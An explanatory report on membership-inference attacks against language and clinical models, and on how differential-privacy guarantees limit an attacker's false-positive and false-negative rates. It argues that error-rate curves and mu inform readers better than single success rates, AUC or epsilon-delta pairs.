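# Reporting membership-inference risk of language models through false positives and false negatives

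## Membership inference and its two kinds of error

A membership-inference attack is a way of examining a trained machine-learning model to guess whether a given item, such as a text or one person's medical record, was in its training data. Items in the training data are called members, and all others are called non-members. In an article for Imperial College London, Ntumba explains that "attack" here means testing whether a model can reveal that someone's data went into it, and that developers run the same test on their own models to see how much they leak.

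Membership inference is older than language models. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that they could tell whether a particular person's DNA was present in a pooled sample, even when that person had contributed less than 0.1% of it. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) reported the first such attack on machine-learning models, including models trained through Google's and Amazon's cloud services. The US standards institute's catalogue of attacks on AI systems (NIST, 2025) now includes membership inference. It gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where anyone who learns that a person was in the study also learns something about that person's health.

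### What an attacker can see

A language model is a program that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers usually train it first on a very large amount of text, much of it from the web (pretraining), and may then train it further on a smaller, specialised collection such as clinical notes (fine-tuning). A released model is one that people outside the developer can use. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) lists three channels for a public release: a web page, an application programming interface (API) that other programs query, and downloadable weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

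The channel determines what an attacker can measure. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model privately, as often as they like, and read the exact probability it gives each token of a text. Someone with query access sends prompts and sees only what the provider chooses to return. That may include token probabilities, but according to *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026), many commercial APIs return less, often only text.

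A model's text output still carries some of the membership signal when its word probabilities are unavailable. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, give the model the opening of a passage, ask for the next word many times, and check how close the answers come to the word that actually follows. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, use a similar method to estimate the missing probabilities. Both teams drew 100 samples per word in most of their tests, but only 10 in the tests that included commercial models, because each query costs money. Having only text therefore makes the attack more expensive and the measurement noisier.

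API access also leaves the provider some control. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, suggests in *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI?* that providers monitor API queries for suspicious patterns, limit their rate and consider withholding confidence scores. A provider who hands over the whole model can do much less of this, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that open weights cannot be recalled. A leakage figure measured before such a release therefore has to remain valid against attacks invented later.

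### Why membership can matter

The harm from membership inference depends mostly on who else is in the training data. The ICO describes a hospital model that predicts when patients will go home. An attacker who already has some data about a person could use the model to infer that the person was in the training set, and so had visited one of the hospitals involved while the data was being collected. The ICO considers the risk smaller if the training set covers a large part of the general population. If the training set consists of patients with dementia or HIV, membership reveals that a person has the condition.

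*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper example, a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Only cancer patients were eligible for the training data, so learning that someone's blood test was in it reveals that the person has had cancer, even if the test results alone would not. In *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), the Technical University of Munich's account of the same study, Knolle imagines a former patient who gave data to research, recovered, and years later applies for private insurance. The insurer has learned through a data broker that the patient's data was in the training set, and charges a high-risk premium without ever explaining why.

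Membership in a web crawl, by contrast, seldom reveals anything about a person. An attacker who learns that a model was trained on someone's public blog post usually learns little, because anyone could already read the post and the crawl took in a vast number of others. But a crawl can pick up a leaked file, and a publisher may want to prove membership for copyright reasons.

Fine-tuning data are more likely than pretraining data to be sensitive, and they are also easier to detect. According to *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), attacks on pretraining data have had limited success, but models memorise more of their fine-tuning data because the sets are much smaller and developers often train on them for several passes.

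The risk in the clinical case is limited because the attacker must already have something to test. Georg Kaissis, one of the study's senior authors, lists three requirements in the TUM account: access to the model, a data point belonging to the target, and computers running comparable models. According to *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), realistic attackers often lack the patient's notes and know only such things as age, medication or a doctor's name. But Knolle and colleagues also tested their attack with only partial records, in one case little more than age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. The attack generally did worse, though some patients remained highly exposed.

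The other qualification is that a model can correctly predict something about a person without leaking her record. It may predict that a woman has a certain condition because the condition is common at her age, and it would have made the same prediction if her record had not been in the training data. Membership inference depends on the difference that including her record makes, so a fair test needs people whose records were left out of the training data as well as people whose records were in it.

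### The guess as a hypothesis test

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) describe the attack as a game in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. A challenger draws a training set from a larger population of data and trains a model on it. The challenger then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker an item from the training set or one from the same population that was not in the set. The attacker queries the model and answers "member" or "non-member".

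Statisticians call this kind of decision a hypothesis test. It starts from a default assumption, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only when the evidence against it is strong enough. Here the null hypothesis is always that the item was *not* in the training set, so flagging an item as a member means rejecting the null hypothesis. If the evidence is too weak for that, the item is left unflagged, but this doesn't prove that it was absent from the training set.

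The evidence takes the form of a score. Niu and colleagues describe the usual starting point, the average log-probability of the text. For a text of L tokens to which the model gives the probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pL, each in the light of the tokens before it,

score = (log p1 + log p2 + … + log pL) / L.

Suppose a clinical note continues "declined the scan", and a model gives these three words the probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. The score is the average of their natural logarithms, about −1.5. A model that had trained on this note might give 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5, for a score of about −0.6. Training raises the probability of the training texts, so these texts, called members, tend to score higher. The attacker picks a threshold, say −1.0, and flags every text that scores above it as a member.

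The attack makes errors because a text's score also depends on how hard the text is to predict. A stock phrase from a discharge letter will score well whether or not the model was trained on that letter, so the attack will flag it wrongly. A garbled or very unusual note may score badly even though it was in the training set, and the attack will miss it. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) attributes the simple attack's many false positives to this variation in difficulty. Better attacks correct for it by training other models, some with the item and some without, and comparing the target model's score with those of each group.

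Corrections usually don't separate the two groups completely, so the threshold has to fall somewhere in the overlap. Raising it means the attack wrongly flags fewer non-members but misses more members, and lowering it does the opposite. The eScience Center's *Empirically evaluating privacy in machine learning II* explains the same tradeoff for an attacker who wants to know whether one person was in a database.

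*Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (de Fondeville, 2026) explains, for readers without statistical training, that where to put the threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error. An insurer who acts on a false positive penalises somebody who never had the disease and never gave any data. An attacker who wants to identify only a few victims with certainty cares little about false negatives.

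### A worked example

Take 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and an attack with its threshold fixed. It flags 200 of the members and 10 of the non-members.

| | Flagged as member | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Non-members | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from these counts.

- The **detection rate**, or true-positive rate, is the share of members that the attack flags: 200 / 1,000 = 20%.
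- The **false-negative rate** (Type II error) is the share of members that it misses: 800 / 1,000 = 80%. It always equals one minus the detection rate.
- The **false-positive rate** (Type I error) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags: 10 / 1,000 = 1%.
- The **attack success rate** is the share of all guesses that are right: (200 + 990) / 2,000 = 59.5%.

Each of the first three rates is calculated from one row of the table. The success rate combines the rows, and with equal numbers of members and non-members it is the average of the detection rate and the share of non-members that the attack correctly identifies, or (20% + 99%) / 2. Most of the attack's correct guesses, 990 out of 1,190, are for non-members. Experiments conventionally use an even split, but in practice the share of members among the people tested, the base rate, may be far lower.

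Random guessing has a success rate of 50% on such a test set. It flags members and non-members equally often, so an attack that detects 1% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% does no better than chance. At its chosen threshold, the invented attack above flags members twenty times as often as non-members.

A real attack did far worse. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested Llemr, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about hospital records. They took 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 from its held-out evaluation data, and scored each pair by the probability that the model gave to the answer. The average scores correspond to a typical token probability of about 14% for members and 11% for non-members, but the two groups overlapped heavily. With the threshold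 set to flag 1% of non-members (100 pairs), the attack caught 1.46% of members (146 pairs). With a looser threshold that flagged 1,000 non-members, it caught 1,334 members. A real attacker would rarely have the exact text, so they also tried rewording the questions and answers first, which made almost no difference.

This is only partly reassuring. The items were question-and-answer pairs, and one patient's history can produce several. As Knolle and colleagues note, an attacker who correctly infers that any one of a patient's records was in the training data has found the patient. Nemecek and colleagues also describe their work as preliminary, and they ran only simple attacks.

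Researchers often summarise the results at every threshold in one number, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen member higher than a randomly chosen non-member, and random guessing gives 0.5. For Llemr, the AUC was 0.54. The AUC of the invented attack is unknown, because the figures 200 and 10 come from a single threshold.

### Three readers

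A developer who has run such a test must decide what to publish. The success rate is a single number that sounds easy to grasp. The false-positive and false-negative rates need some explaining, and lowering one tends to raise the other. However, they separate two mistakes that affect different people, and they can be used to interpret differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how well any attack can do. Whether the two error rates are more informative than the success rate may depend on who has to act on them.

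One reader is an official at a data-protection authority, who must judge whether a model exposes personal data and whether different developers' figures are comparable. Another is on a company's release board and must choose between an API and open weights, knowing that only the API release can be reversed. Knolle's team want developers to assess the risk to individual patients before that decision. The third is a person whose data went into the model. She wants to know how likely it is that somebody holding her record could identify her as part of the training data, and how much an insurer should believe them if they did. An average over 2,000 guesses does not show her either.

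## How differential privacy limits the two errors

Differential privacy is a property of a randomised procedure that computes something from a dataset, such as an average or a trained model. A procedure has this property if adding or removing one person's data changes the probabilities of its possible results only a little. Someone who sees the result then has little evidence about whether that person's data was used. Because differential privacy is a property of the procedure, inspecting one finished model cannot confirm it.

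The procedure has to be random. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) illustrates this with a group's average cholesterol level. Anyone who knew the levels of all but one member of the group could work out the missing one from the exact average. If the publisher adds random noise, that calculation becomes unreliable, and in a large group the noise can be small enough to leave the average useful.

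The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, each calculated from a batch of training examples. DP-SGD draws each batch at random, caps how much any one example can contribute to a step, and adds noise. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) states that almost all leading methods of private training build on DP-SGD, including those for fine-tuning language models.

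Two numbers, epsilon (ε) and delta (δ), state how strong the protection is. Take a training set D₀ that lacks one person's data, and a training set D₁ that is identical except that it includes them. Write M for the training procedure. In the definition that Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, use, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

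Pr[M(D₁) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₀) in S] + δ,

and if the same holds with D₀ and D₁ exchanged.

The factor is e raised to the power epsilon, where e is about 2.718. With epsilon at 1 and delta at 0, no set of results can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the person's data as without them. With epsilon at 4, the factor is about 55. Delta allows for rare results that exceed the factor, and developers often set it somewhat below one divided by the number of records. When delta is 0, researchers call the guarantee pure differential privacy.

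### From the definition to the two errors

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether one particular woman's record was in the training data. Whatever method he uses, it amounts to sorting all the models that the training could have produced into those on which he would flag her and those on which he would not. Let S be the models on which he flags her. If her record was absent, flagging her is a false positive, and its probability is Pr[M(D₀) in S]. If her record was present, flagging her is a detection, and its probability is Pr[M(D₁) in S]. Putting these names into the definition gives a limit on detection:

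detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

A limit on misses comes from the models on which he does not flag her. If her record was absent, he leaves her unflagged with a probability of one minus the false-positive rate. If it was present, the probability is the false-negative rate. The definition, with D₀ and D₁ exchanged, then says that

1 − false-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-negative rate + δ.

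*Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) derives the limits in the same way and also uses the null hypothesis that the record is absent.

The rates in these formulas are probabilities for one person over repeated training runs, while those in the earlier worked example were shares of a thousand people. Limits that hold for each person also hold on average, as long as the members and non-members in the test come from the same population.

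When false positives are rare, the limit on detection is stricter than the limit on misses. With epsilon at 1 and a negligible delta, an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 10% can detect at most 27% of members. At a false-positive rate of 50%, the same formula gives 136%, so it sets no real limit. Under the limit on misses, however, the attacker must still miss at least 18% of members.

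Kairouz and colleagues credit Wasserman and Zhou (2010) with proving that pure differential privacy implies limits of this kind. Kairouz and colleagues extended the result to any δ and proved the converse, that a procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if every attack obeys both limits for every pair of datasets. The two error limits are therefore equivalent to the definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

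On a graph with the false-positive rate along the bottom and the false-negative rate up the side, a perfect attack sits in the bottom left corner, where both rates are zero. Random guessing lies on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where the two rates add up to 100%. The two limits are straight lines that cut off the bottom left corner and cross where both error rates equal (1 − δ) / (1 + e^ε), which is 27% for an epsilon of 1, 1.8% for an epsilon of 4 and 0.03% for an epsilon of 8.

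At a false-positive rate of 1%, an epsilon of 1 limits the detection rate to 2.7%. Raising epsilon to 4 raises that limit about twentyfold, to 54.6 × 1%, or about 55%. At an epsilon of 8, the limit is 99.97%, which barely constrains an attack.

The hypothetical attack in the worked example caught 20% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. If delta is negligible, this is possible only when epsilon is at least about 3, because 20% is 20 times 1% and e³ is about 20. Auditors use the same arithmetic to prove that a model leaks.

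### The best possible attack

Epsilon and delta set limits on the two errors that hold for every procedure with those parameters. A particular procedure may protect people better, and its trade-off curve shows by how much. For each false-positive rate, the curve gives the lowest false-negative rate any attack can reach. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, identifies the attack that reaches this minimum.

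Suppose the attacker can tolerate a false-positive rate of 1%. Each model that training could have produced has one probability without the woman's record and another with it. Adding a model to the list on which he flags her raises his false-positive rate by the first probability and his detection rate by the second. He therefore starts with the models whose probability her record increases by the largest factor, and works down until his false-positive rate reaches 1%. Any other list with the same false-positive rate would replace some of these models with others that add less to his detection rate for the same increase in his false-positive rate.

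The attacker ranks models by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that training produces a given model with the record in the data, divided by the probability without it. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) shows that the "privacy loss" that differential privacy restricts behaves exactly like the statistic of a likelihood-ratio test. Pure differential privacy caps the ratio at e^ε, so whichever models the attacker treats as evidence of membership, the true-positive rate is at most e^ε times the false-positive rate.

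*Hypothesis Testing Interpretation of DP* (Brown and Tang, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker achieves the highest detection rate that differential privacy allows for a given false-positive rate. In the example, a randomised-response device reports a person's true membership status with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε), and otherwise reports the opposite. With an epsilon of 1, the report is correct 73% of the time. An attacker who always accepts it detects 73% of members and wrongly flags 27% of non-members. To lower his false-positive rate to 1%, he flags at random only 3.7% of the people reported as members. His detection rate is then 3.7% of 73%, or 2.7%, which is the most that an epsilon of 1 allows at that false-positive rate.

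They also describe a leaky version that reveals the true answer outright with probability delta. Its trade-off curve matches the limits for epsilon and delta everywhere, so nobody can tighten the limits without knowing more about the procedure than those two numbers.

Knowing which kind of noise was used can tell us more about an attacker's errors than epsilon alone. Laplace noise, a common choice for published statistics, is an example. *Investigating Statistical Privacy Frameworks from the Perspective of Hypothesis Testing* derives the best attack on a number published with this noise, in which the attacker flags the person if the number falls beyond a threshold. Brown and Tang compare the resulting curve of false positives against false negatives with the curve for randomised response at the same epsilon. The two curves coincide at the ends, but in the middle the attacker does worse against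 Laplace noise.

Nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio exactly for a large language model, because it depends on how likely training was to produce the model's particular weights with and without the record. Attackers who train comparison models are trying to estimate this ratio.

### One number for a whole curve

DP-SGD can take thousands of steps, and each one gives the attacker a little more information. The simplest accounting adds up the steps' epsilons and deltas, which greatly overstates the leak. Kairouz and colleagues found the tightest possible rule for combining steps when only each step's epsilon and delta are known. But according to Dong and colleagues, no single epsilon-delta pair can describe the exact trade-off curve of the combined steps. They proposed defining privacy by the curve itself and proved that when a procedure combines many steps that each leak little, its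 curve approaches one particular shape.

The shape of the trade-off between the two errors comes from a guessing game. Somebody draws a number from one of two bell curves, both with a standard deviation of 1, one centred on 0 and the other on μ (mu). The attacker sees the number and guesses which curve it came from. A procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if inferring membership from its result is at least as hard as winning this game. A larger μ moves the curves further apart and makes the guess easier.

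Write Φ(x) for the share of the standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ for the reverse calculation. The lowest possible false-negative rate is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − false-positive rate) − μ),

and the highest possible detection rate is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + μ).

For a false-positive rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹ gives −2.33, because 1% of the bell curve lies below that point. Adding a mu of 1 gives −1.33. Since 9.2% of the curve lies below −1.33, no attack with a 1% false-positive rate can detect more than 9.2% of members.

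When the noise follows a bell curve (the Gaussian mechanism), mu is the largest change that one person can make to the published number, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Over several releases, the squares of the individual mus add up to the square of the combined mu, so a hundred releases with a mu of 0.1 each have a combined mu of 1.

Gomez and colleagues tabulate the highest detection rates for a range of values of mu. The table below gives some of their rows and adds the epsilon that corresponds to each mu at a delta of 10⁻⁵, which Kulynych and Honkela (2026) calculate in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*.

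| μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Highest detection rate at 0.1% false positives | At 1% false positives | At 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5% | 3.4% | 22% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 1.8% | 9.2% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 7.1 | 5.6% | 20% | 59% |
| 2 | 10 | 14% | 37% | 76% |

Dong and colleagues consider a mu of 0.5 reasonably private and a mu of 1 borderline. They think a mu of 3 gives almost no privacy, since an attacker could keep both error rates at 7%. These are judgements, and someone with more to lose might choose a different threshold.

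The figures also give limits for other attacks, such as guessing a patient's diagnosis or reconstructing a record. Gomez and colleagues explain that the column headings can stand for an attacker's chance of success before seeing the model. If that chance was 10% and mu is 1, access to the model can raise it to at most 39%.

Under a Gaussian guarantee with mu at 1, an attack can flag members about 9 times as often as non-members at a false-positive rate of 1%, 18 times as often at 0.1%, and 55 times as often at 0.001%. This ratio keeps growing as false positives become rarer, whereas pure differential privacy caps it at e^ε at every threshold. An attacker who wants to be nearly certain about a few victims works at these low false-positive rates, so a report that gave only the figure for 10% would leave out the risk to those victims.

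### Why one epsilon-delta pair misinforms

Developers usually publish a single pair of epsilon and delta values, such as an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10⁻⁵. Gomez and colleagues argue that this misrepresents most real training procedures. A procedure normally satisfies infinitely many pairs, with larger epsilons matched to smaller deltas. Each pair rules out some attacks that the others allow, so a reader who knows only one pair has to assume that every attack it allows is possible.

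The paper's main example is an image classifier that De and colleagues trained with DP-SGD, at an epsilon of 8 and a delta of 10⁻⁵. From epsilon and delta alone, the paper gives a limit of 99.95% on the share of members that an attack with a 10% false-positive rate could detect. (Using exactly these values in the limit on misses gives 99.97%, which makes no practical difference.) The exact curve of the trade-off between the two errors lowers this limit to 61%. Privacy accountant software can calculate the curve from the amount of noise, the share of the data in each batch and the number of steps.

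Gomez and colleagues find that a mu of 1.57 reproduces the classifier's trade-off curve almost perfectly. One of their tables lists a mu of 1.3 for the same classifier, but at a false-positive rate of 10% that would allow only 51% detection, while 1.57 allows the 61% on the curve. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a mu of 1.57 allows 22% detection, while the epsilon and delta pair again allows nearly 100%.

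The distortion also occurs at smaller epsilons. Kulynych's *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!* gives the example of a Gaussian mechanism with an epsilon of 2. Based on the (ε, δ) pair alone, an attacker could get both error rates down to about 12%. The mechanism's actual trade-off curve shows that the attacker can't get both below about 40%.

If each procedure is reported with a single pair of epsilon and delta, a regulator who ranks procedures by epsilon can also get the order wrong. A Gaussian mechanism with an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10⁻⁹ has a mu of 1.26. One with an epsilon of 6 at a delta of 10⁻⁵ has a mu of 1.31, so it is slightly less private at every false-positive rate, despite its smaller epsilon. At 1% false positives, the ceilings on the true-positive rate are about 14% and 15%. Deltas are likely to differ in practice because developers tie delta to the size of the dataset.

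Earlier work on Gaussian differential privacy relied on approximations that could overstate the protection. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose that developers calculate the exact trade-off curve and publish the smallest mu whose curve never indicates more protection than the exact one. A mu chosen this way may understate the protection.

The proposal measures how well mu fits by its regret, which is how far the exact curve would have to shift down and to the left before it showed no more protection than the mu curve at any point. For the image classifier, the regret is about 0.1% for mu and nearly 22% for the single pair. The proposal treats mu as a practically complete description when the regret is below 1%. At that level, mu overstates the largest gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate by at most two percentage points. As a rule of thumb, DP-SGD meets this threshold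 if it runs for at least 400 steps with a noise setting of 2 or more.

Mu describes some other procedures poorly, including randomised response, especially where false positives are rare. With epsilon at 1, the smallest valid mu for randomised response is about 1.23, which would allow a detection rate of up to 14% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The true maximum is 2.7%, so publishing mu would overstate the possible detection rate at that point about fivefold.

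If the only known guarantee for a procedure is one pair of epsilon and delta, with delta above 0, no finite mu is valid, because the procedure could reveal a member with probability delta and no risk of a false positive, which the Gaussian curve excludes. Nobody has yet worked out a general trade-off curve for several other methods, including one that publishes only the winner of a noisy vote. In these cases, Gomez and colleagues advise developers to publish the tightest guarantee they have, in addition to the usual epsilon at a fixed delta.

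Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, agree that a single (ε, δ) pair misleads, but they object to reporting μ from Gaussian differential privacy instead. Existing guidance uses ε, and μ is on a different scale. Converting to μ can also reverse the privacy ranking of two procedures, one that adds Laplace noise and one that adds Gaussian noise of equal variance. They suggest choosing a false-positive rate, finding the highest detection rate an attack could reach at that false-positive rate, and reporting the ε that would give the same maximum under pure differential privacy.

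They apply this to the redistricting data from the 2020 US census, for which the Census Bureau published an epsilon of 19.61 at a delta of 10⁻¹⁰. That pair alone permits almost perfect detection. The equivalent epsilon is much lower, at about 4.25 for a false-positive rate of 1%, 2.94 for 5% and 3.18 for 10%, but these values still allow detection rates of up to roughly 70%, 95% and 96%. The census guarantee is therefore stronger than one would judge from 19.61 alone, but still weak against the best conceivable attacker. The example also shows a drawback of the proposal, since the equivalent epsilon falls as the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 5%, even though the attacker's maximum detection rate goes up.

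Kulynych and Honkela address the mismatch of scales with a conversion to mu for people who are used to pure epsilon. They recommend setting mu to one fifth of epsilon as a cautious general rule, or to one third where rare events can be ignored. No conversion is exact because the two curves have different shapes. A mu of 1 matches a pure epsilon of 2.2 at a false-positive rate of 1%, but an epsilon of 4.0 at 0.001%. Anyone who has the detection ceilings doesn't need the conversion.

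### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds against every attacker, including one who knows far more than a real attacker would. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (Su, 2024) describes an attacker who knows the probability of every possible result with and without the person's record. The attacker that Kulynych and Honkela describe also has all the other records in the dataset. No later use of the finished weights can weaken the guarantee, whether through a clever sequence of prompts or a method nobody has invented yet, which makes it especially valuable for open weights.

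The limits also cover the worst case, since they apply to any dataset and any record in it, including an unusual record that changes the training as much as a record can. Most people's records change it much less. According to Gomez and colleagues, audits come close to the calculated curve when the auditor may choose the entire training set, often a pathological one. So the 61% for the image classifier is an upper limit for any one training example, and the share of its real training images that an attacker could detect may be much lower. A data subject can rely on this limit without knowing whether her own record is unusual, but it is not an estimate of her risk.

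The "one record" that D₁ contains and D₀ lacks is called the privacy unit. It can be a sequence of tokens, as for Google's language model VaultGemma, a document, or everything that one person contributed. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) defines Gaussian differential privacy for an arbitrary notion of neighbouring datasets, so the mathematics works for any of these units, but the same mu gives a very different guarantee for each.

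Dong and colleagues show that if a guarantee of mu holds for one record, a guarantee of k times mu holds for a group of k records, and that in general no smaller value does. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model with a mu of 0.5 and a single clinical note as the unit. For a patient with one note, the detection ceiling at a false-positive rate of 1% is 3.4%. For a patient with four notes, mu rises to 2 and the ceiling to 37%. With ten notes, mu is 5 and the ceiling is above 99%. A mu of 0.5 may therefore look respectable while giving the least protection to patients with the longest histories, who may have the most to hide. If the unit were the patient instead of the note, every patient would have the same ceiling.

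The value of mu also depends on which datasets the guarantee compares. Some guarantees compare a dataset with and without one record, which matches the question of membership. Others compare two datasets of the same size in which one record replaces another. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding one, so restating an add-or-remove guarantee for replacement can double mu. Two developers could publish different values of mu for the same training run for this reason alone.

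Other people's data can also reveal information about a person. A colleague's letter may quote hers, or a relative's medical record may closely resemble hers. *Investigating Statistical Privacy Frameworks* finds that such correlations between records, and the attacker's prior beliefs about the target, change how much the attacker can infer at a given epsilon. It recommends considering both when choosing epsilon, which requires the developer to guess what attackers know.

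Differential privacy does not stop a model from revealing facts about people in general. Learning such facts is usually the purpose of the analysis, and Near, Darais and colleagues write in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* that a privacy-preserving analysis provides useful information about the population. In Su's example, a study under strict differential privacy can establish the link between smoking and lung cancer, and an insurer who knows that a man smokes can then raise his premium. The man's own record makes almost no difference to the study's result, as in the earlier example of a condition that is common at a woman's age.

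## Attack success rates compared with pairs of error rates

Attacks that behave very differently can have the same success rate. The invented attack in the worked example flagged 200 of 1,000 members and 10 of 1,000 non-members, so 59.5% of its guesses were right. A selective attack that flagged 190 of the members and none of the non-members would have the same success rate, because it would be right about 190 members and all 1,000 non-members, or 1,190 of 2,000 guesses. So would an indiscriminate attack that flagged 595 of the members and 405 of the non-members, because it would be right about 595 of each.

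The two attacks pose very different risks to the people in the data. If the selective attack never flags a non-member, all 190 people it flags were certainly in the training data and have been exposed. A flag from the indiscriminate attack raises the chance that someone is a member from 50% to only 59.5%. An insurer who acted on 1,000 of these flags would be wrong about 405 people and could not tell which ones, so the attack exposes nobody. A release board cannot distinguish the two attacks by success rate alone, but it can by their error rates, which are 0% false positives and 81% false negatives for the selective attack and 40.5% of each for the indiscriminate one.

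A false-positive rate of exactly zero is hard to confirm by testing. An attack with a true false-positive rate of 0.3% would still flag none of 1,000 non-members in about one test out of twenty.

### Detection at low false-positive rates

Carlini and colleagues found this problem in a real attack. They trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small photographs, and used the other half as non-members. The attack, which Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) described in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, flags an image as a member when the classifier's error on it is small. It succeeded about 60% of the time.

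Carlini's team then examined the attack's most confident guesses. It was right about only 48% of the images it labelled members because their errors were in the smallest 1%, but about all of those it labelled non-members because their errors were in the largest 1%. A classifier seldom makes a large error on an image it has trained on, but it makes small errors on many easy images it has never seen. The attack could therefore reliably identify only non-members, and at false-positive rates below 20% it did no better than chance. Another attack, by Long and colleagues, was more dangerous because it detected more members when false positives were rare, but its success rate was only 53.5%, so a ranking by success rate would have put it last.

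Carlini and colleagues also object that the success rate weights both kinds of error equally, although attackers often care about only one. Someone trying to extract training text may have a model generate thousands of passages and then use membership inference to pick out the genuine ones. If this attacker misses a genuine passage, he loses one of many, but a false positive leads him to take an invented passage for a real one.

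"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends publishing the whole curve of detection rates against false-positive rates, on logarithmic axes that make the region below 1% visible. Developers who want a summary can also report the detection rate at a fixed, very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. By this measure, the paper's own attack, which trains comparison models with and without the item, was ten times as powerful as earlier ones.

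Many researchers have since adopted the recommendation, often reporting the AUC as well. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for attacks on fine-tuned language models, averaged over eleven datasets. The strongest earlier attack had an AUC of 0.754 but detected only 5.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. The paper's new attack compares the fine-tuned model with its publicly available base model over many short stretches of a text, instead of averaging over the whole text. It raised the AUC by about a ninth, to 0.839, and almost tripled the detection rate, to 14.6%, so the AUC alone would have understated how much the threat had grown.

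### Why the AUC has the same fault

The AUC can have the same problem, even though it does not depend on a single threshold. For an attack that answers only "member" or "non-member", the AUC equals the success rate on an evenly split test set, provided that ties count as half. The selective and the indiscriminate attack both have an AUC of 0.595.

When an attack gives graded scores, the AUC averages the detection rate over every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%. Most of that range is useless to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues point out that false-positive rates above 50% contribute more than half of the AUC of the weak attack on their image classifier. They also describe a hypothetical attack that identifies 0.1% of the members with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. They put its AUC at about 0.51, but the exact figure is 0.5005. Both figures are below the AUC of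 the weak attack, which could not identify anyone.

De Fondeville gives an example in which the publishing procedure itself leaks data. The procedure usually publishes a fixed value that carries no information, but sometimes it publishes a record chosen at random from the dataset. Suppose the dataset holds 1,000 patients and the procedure publishes a record half the time. Each patient's record then has a 0.05% chance of being published. An attacker who flags a patient only on seeing her record makes no false positives and detects 0.05% of members. The best possible attack has an AUC of about 0.5003, so its curve is almost indistinguishable from that of random guessing, even though half of all releases expose a patient's medical record.

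Reporting detection at a low false-positive rate barely helps here. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the best attack detects 0.15% of members, which still looks close to chance. The leak becomes obvious only at a rate such as 0.001%, where the attack detects 0.051% of members, 51 times the false-positive rate. De Fondeville therefore checks whether an attack can detect any members with a false-positive rate of zero. If it can, he says that the procedure fails catastrophically.

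De Fondeville mentions a real procedure of this kind, which publishes a private median or other quantile by always picking one of the values in the dataset. If it publishes a patient's unusual value, an attacker who knows that value also knows that she was included. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues write in *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024) that DP-SGD does not have this weakness. For procedures that do, they advise setting delta far below one divided by the number of records. In the example with 1,000 patients, a delta of 0.05% is half of that fraction, which is clearly too high.

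### The case for a single number

Single numbers have the advantage that they fit in a table and a regulator can always rank models by them. Two trade-off curves may cross, so that one model leaks more at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the other leaks more at 10%. Someone then has to decide which false-positive rate matters more before ranking the models.

The best candidate for a single number is the membership advantage, which Yeom and colleagues defined as the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. On an evenly split test set, it equals twice the success rate minus one. The selective attack (19 − 0), the indiscriminate attack (59.5 − 40.5) and the attack from the worked example (20 − 1) all have an advantage of 19 percentage points, so the advantage, like the success rate, fails to distinguish them. It is useful because a limit on it has implications for other attacks.

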